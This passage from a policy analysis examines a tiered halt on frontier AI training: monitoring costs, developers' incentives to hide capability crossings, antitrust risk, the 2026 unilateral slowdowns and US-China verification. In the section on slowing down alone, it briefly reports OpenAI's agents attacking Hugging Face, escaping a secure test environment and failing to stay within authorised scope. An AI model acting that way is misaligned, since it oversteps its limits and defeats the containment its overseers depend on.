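B needs almost ten times as much monitoring as D, which is about the ratio between a strict check and a light one in the invented units. The regulator could save money on distant developers, but not much on B. Three months into the halt, C's window will have shrunk to 2.3 months and its requirement will have more than doubled, to 0.16 findings a month.

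The total burden therefore rises during the halt even if no developer joins the watch list. If the response takes five months, B needs strict checks from the first day, and C crosses the approach line after 2.3 months. D joins the watch list after 5.7 months and crosses the line after 8.8. If a year of checks on one developer costs 100 units when strict and 10 when light, the first year costs 312 units, excluding the search and standby teams. Strict checks on all four developers from the start would cost 400, so the tiers save only 22%. If monthly reports cut the response to three months, B, C and D spend longer under light checks and the cost falls to 280. The extra reports would lower the total cost if they cost less than 32 units, even before counting the value of an earlier warning.

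## Incentives for the halted developer, its rivals and their governments

Checking a halt takes more work if developers have strong reasons to evade it. In the four-developer example, A has to stop training when its model crosses the trigger, while B, about 3.2 months behind, may continue, so no company would want to be in A's position.

### Why a developer might avoid being first

A developer usually learns what its model can do before outsiders do. If it reports the trigger ability, it has to stop while its rivals continue, so crossing first is worse for it than crossing second. It can delay the halt by testing less, reporting late, keeping its runs just under the approach line or moving work to affiliates, and it has good reason to do so if inspectors probably won't notice. The regulator could then know less about dangerous models than it would without the rule, because developers would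 have less reason to hide results if they lost nothing by reporting them.

These premises are only partly true. A company can't hide that it has crossed the trigger unless its staff stay silent. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release, and that some want to stop training new ones.

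Crossing first may also be less of a disadvantage than it seems. A can keep selling its model, and B has to stop at the same level, so B can erase A's lead but can't build one of its own. Still, a three-month lead is valuable. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling even a six-week delay "very substantial", because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

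If outsiders test every model on a fixed schedule, a developer can't avoid setting off the capability trigger by not testing for it. Amodei wants companies to assess risks before each new training run and before internal use, as well as before release, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). These assessments could reveal a dangerous model much earlier than a pre-release test would, but they depend on companies cooperating honestly. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't easily game.

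To deter late reporting, the penalty has to outweigh the progress a developer makes in the meantime. Suppose the regulator discovers a late report with probability *q* and then extends the halt by *k* months for every month of delay. A developer that hides a crossing for a month gains a month of training and expects to lose *q* × *k* months, so *k* has to be greater than 1/*q*. Each month of delay therefore has to add more than two months to the halt if the regulator discovers half of all late reports, and more than ten if it discovers a tenth. But a penalty that large would discourage a developer that had already waited from confessing, so the regulator would need a lower one for those that came forward.

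Staying under the approach line is harmless if the developer really is that far from the trigger, but it is a problem if the developer uses the time to store up better methods.

Rules on affiliates would count all the computation behind a model, whoever did it. Suppose the line is at 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and B pretrains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ before a subsidiary post-trains it with another 10²⁶. Neither company crosses the line by itself, but the model's total is 3 × 10²⁶. A rule limited to subsidiaries would miss an independent partner that did the same work under contract. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, the group behind the draft treaty, would go further and forbid people and companies in member countries from funding, hosting, supervising or equipping banned research anywhere. That duty would work for A, whose research the halt restricts, but would do little about B, because B's partners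 would be helping with lawful work.

How much A loses by going first also depends on when each halt ends. The table assumes that A crosses the trigger at month 0, B at month 3.2 and C at month 7.3.

| Rule for ending the halt | A resumes | B resumes | C resumes | A's lead over B on resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One date for everyone, a year after A crosses | Month 12 | Month 12 | Month 12 | None |
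| A year from each developer's own crossing | Month 12 | Month 15.2 | Month 19.3 | 3.2 months |

With separate dates, A gets its lead back and gains nothing by letting B cross first. But the regulator would have to let A resume building stronger models on a date fixed in advance, whether or not its safeguards were ready. If the regulator could extend A's halt, the promise of a fixed date would be worth less to A. Separate dates also remove the penalty for being first, but any developer that reports a crossing still loses a year, so it still has a reason to hide one.

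A waiting period after each new model would treat developers equally and would not need a capability trigger. Amodei wants Congress to stop companies from using a much stronger new model to improve its successors for the first 60 to 90 days, with narrow exceptions for safety work. Anthropic already waits 14 days. The first company to build such a model would wait as long as the next, but the rule would only slow research rather than halt it.

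Unequal treatment also gives officials a way to punish a company they dislike. The AI Futures Project notes that a government can't easily do this with a limit on research computing, which applies equally to all frontier companies, but could do it through assessors' judgements of risk. A halt based on one company's test results is open to the same abuse. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports a complaint by Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video startup, that Amodei wrote pages on aligning AI and nothing on aligning the officials who could shut it down. Abuse would be harder if two independent groups had to confirm the trigger test result.

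### Whether a halt locks in the leaders

Smaller companies have the opposite worry, that a halt would protect whoever is ahead. David Bellamy of the Institute of Foundation Models, an open-source AI developer backed by the United Arab Emirates, told NPR in September that under an industry-wide freeze, whoever has the strongest model "is going to dominate the market share" (New England Public Media, *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, 2026). He estimates that the institute's model is about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, said that a "blanket, privately coordinated slowdown" would lock in the advantage of the few developers with the most compute, capital and distribution. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, warned that rivals shut out of the market would have to sell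 themselves to a leader or close.

These criticisms apply much more to a universal halt than to a tiered one. A universal halt would keep the institute six months behind for as long as it lasted, whereas a tiered halt would let it keep training until it approached the level at which A had stopped. A would lose its lead under a tiered halt because the institute could catch up, but that also means the halt wouldn't lock in A's lead, so critics can't make both objections at full strength against the same design.

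The leaders would keep some advantages, including the capital and distribution that Frosst mentions. A halted company could also move its research chips to serving customers and cut its prices while smaller rivals were spending heavily to catch up.

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large companies can absorb fixed compliance costs that startups can't. He also says it wouldn't work for the many small custom models that businesses use. Light checks would be a fixed cost too, but only developers near the frontier would pay for most of them, and those small models would be far outside the watch list. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts that the plan is regulatory capture. According to UA.News, he argues that real capture happens over years and mostly in private, while the debate about AI rules is public.

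### The law on slowing down together

On 18 September, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow development and that this would make paid subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers across the country (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

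The alleged agreement consists mainly of Amodei's first pacing essay and the supportive replies that the heads of the other three companies posted the same day. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the complaint also cites Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver and Sam Altman's reply that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down on its own for safety. They also don't object to the companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

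The court had not ruled by 19 November. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, American courts condemn a bare agreement between competitors to limit output, whatever its purpose, but weigh benefits against harms when the restriction is part of a legitimate joint project. A promise to slow down together is therefore much riskier than a joint safety research programme in which each company sets its own timetable. An existing law on cooperative research gives only partial protection.

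Another law firm, Vinson & Elkins, also thinks joint safety tests are lawful but a pact to slow innovation would be hard to defend, according to The Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio (Video)* (2026). Bedoya and Jonathan Kanter, a former head of antitrust at the Justice Department, say companies don't need an exemption to cooperate on safety.

In a tiered halt, A may therefore stop whenever it likes, but B can't safely promise A that it will stop at the same level. A privately run watch list would also create a problem because A would learn the size and timing of B's next training run. A law could avoid most of these problems by having developers report those figures only to the regulator and letting the regulator order both halts.

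The companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, which the Trump administration called "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. President Trump and the leading companies signed a voluntary self-regulation accord on 29 September, but it gives them no immunity, as The Legal 500 notes.

### Slowing down alone in 2026

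OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed down in 2026 while their rivals kept working, which gives some idea of what halting a single developer would be like. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, slowed its broader development and paused work on its Astra model, according to Holland & Knight. On 18 August it announced that it had imposed a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. In late September Fortune reported that OpenAI's agents had again escaped a secure test environment and that the company was pausing training for a second time. The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

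Competitors kept releasing models. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, then Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Freedom Bunker counts four Gemini 4 models released by Google between mid-October and 18 November.

These dates fit the argument that rivals keep going when one developer stops. They don't show how far the pauses set OpenAI back, or that the pauses helped its rivals, which had probably begun work on the models well before. OpenAI also stopped because its agents had misbehaved, not because a model had reached an ability that regulators had defined beforehand, and it decided for itself when to start again. Nobody was monitoring its rivals under a common rule, so the episode can't show how B would behave on a watch list.

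In October, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result, according to the blog Tech Trenches. Before going public, Anthropic also warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. Its later six-week delay in pretraining would use up less than half of a lead like A's over B. According to the blog, nobody outside the company saw the original start date, so nobody can confirm the delay. Anthropic's share price rose about 7% on the day Amodei announced the delay, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise doesn't show that investors thought the delay would do the company no harm.

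Anthropic has also made its promises depend on its rivals. In February 2026 it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need. It had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but Semafor reported that it would no longer pause without a significant lead over competitors. In June, according to Tech Trenches, it pledged to slow down only if every rival did the same. In September it committed on its own to letting outsiders observe its work, but not to slowing down, as Infobae notes in *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). The pretraining delay doesn't depend on its rivals, but Anthropic alone decides when it ends.

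A developer that promises to halt only if it is far enough ahead protects itself, but the promise has no effect when several developers are close together. Suppose developer A will stop only if it is at least six months ahead. If developer B is 3.2 months behind, A keeps training, and B won't stop either if it has the same policy. Under a tiered halt, B must stop at the same capability level however small A's lead is. This assurance helps A only if the regulator can halt B in time.

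### A watched developer in another country

If B is a Chinese company, an American regulator can't put it on a watch list without Beijing's help. Even light checks would expose the size and location of B's data centres and the timing of its next large run, which a government might regard as military secrets. Beijing might also suspect that the list exists to protect America's lead. The Indian Express reports that Amodei has argued that a slowdown mustn't let China overtake the United States, and that he supports restricting China's access to advanced chips. China Daily, a state newspaper, called the September proposal a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

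Governments may have commercial reasons to refuse too. The MIRI Technical Governance Team expects companies outside an agreement to undercut those that pay for compliance, and to lobby their governments against joining. The team would give members access to supervised computing for useful applications, ban imports of AI services from countries that stayed out, and deny those countries chips. Governments should find light checks easier to accept than the halt the team proposes, because a developer under light checks could keep training. But the United States already restricts the chips that China can buy, so threatening to withhold them would put less pressure on China. Amodei wants those restrictions to stay.

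The US and Chinese governments have at least agreed to talk. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the White House announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The US calls the accompanying talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The hotline could carry incident reports, which are one part of the light checks, but declaring chips and testing models would need a further agreement.

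Trump opposes a slowdown and wrote that only China is happy about it. Susan Rice, a national security adviser under President Obama, wants the two countries to negotiate a freeze on training and releasing new models until both can ensure that people stay in control. Amodei wrote in September that an agreement with China needs either "ironclad verifiability" or limits modest enough that cheating wouldn't be "militarily existential", according to New England Public Media. Light checks could not be ironclad, since a government could hide an entire cluster from them. They would meet Amodei's standard only if each country could survive the other's cheating.

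If Beijing refused, the United States could still halt A and rely on its lead. ChinaTalk argues that Chinese developers learn so much from American ones that slowing the leader would slow them too. It expects limits on computing or automated research to use up part of the American lead, but probably not all of it. If American companies instead held back each finished model for another six months, Chinese developers would lose roughly six months of new models to learn from, so the gap might hardly change. ChinaTalk concludes that this strengthens the case for regulating without an agreement.

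The AI Futures Project also favours starting with domestic rules, but thinks they can gain only about a year. It says the United States could speed up again if China were about to become dominant. The MIRI Technical Governance Team considers a halt by the leading country alone insufficient. The three agree more than it seems, since a lead of several months could protect a short halt but not a long one.

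A tiered halt would slow Chinese developers less than a halt of all American companies would, because they could still learn from B and C. The regulator could promise to let A resume if a foreign developer came close to the trigger. A would then benefit from exaggerating how close that developer was, and the regulator would have no inspectors at the foreign developer to check.
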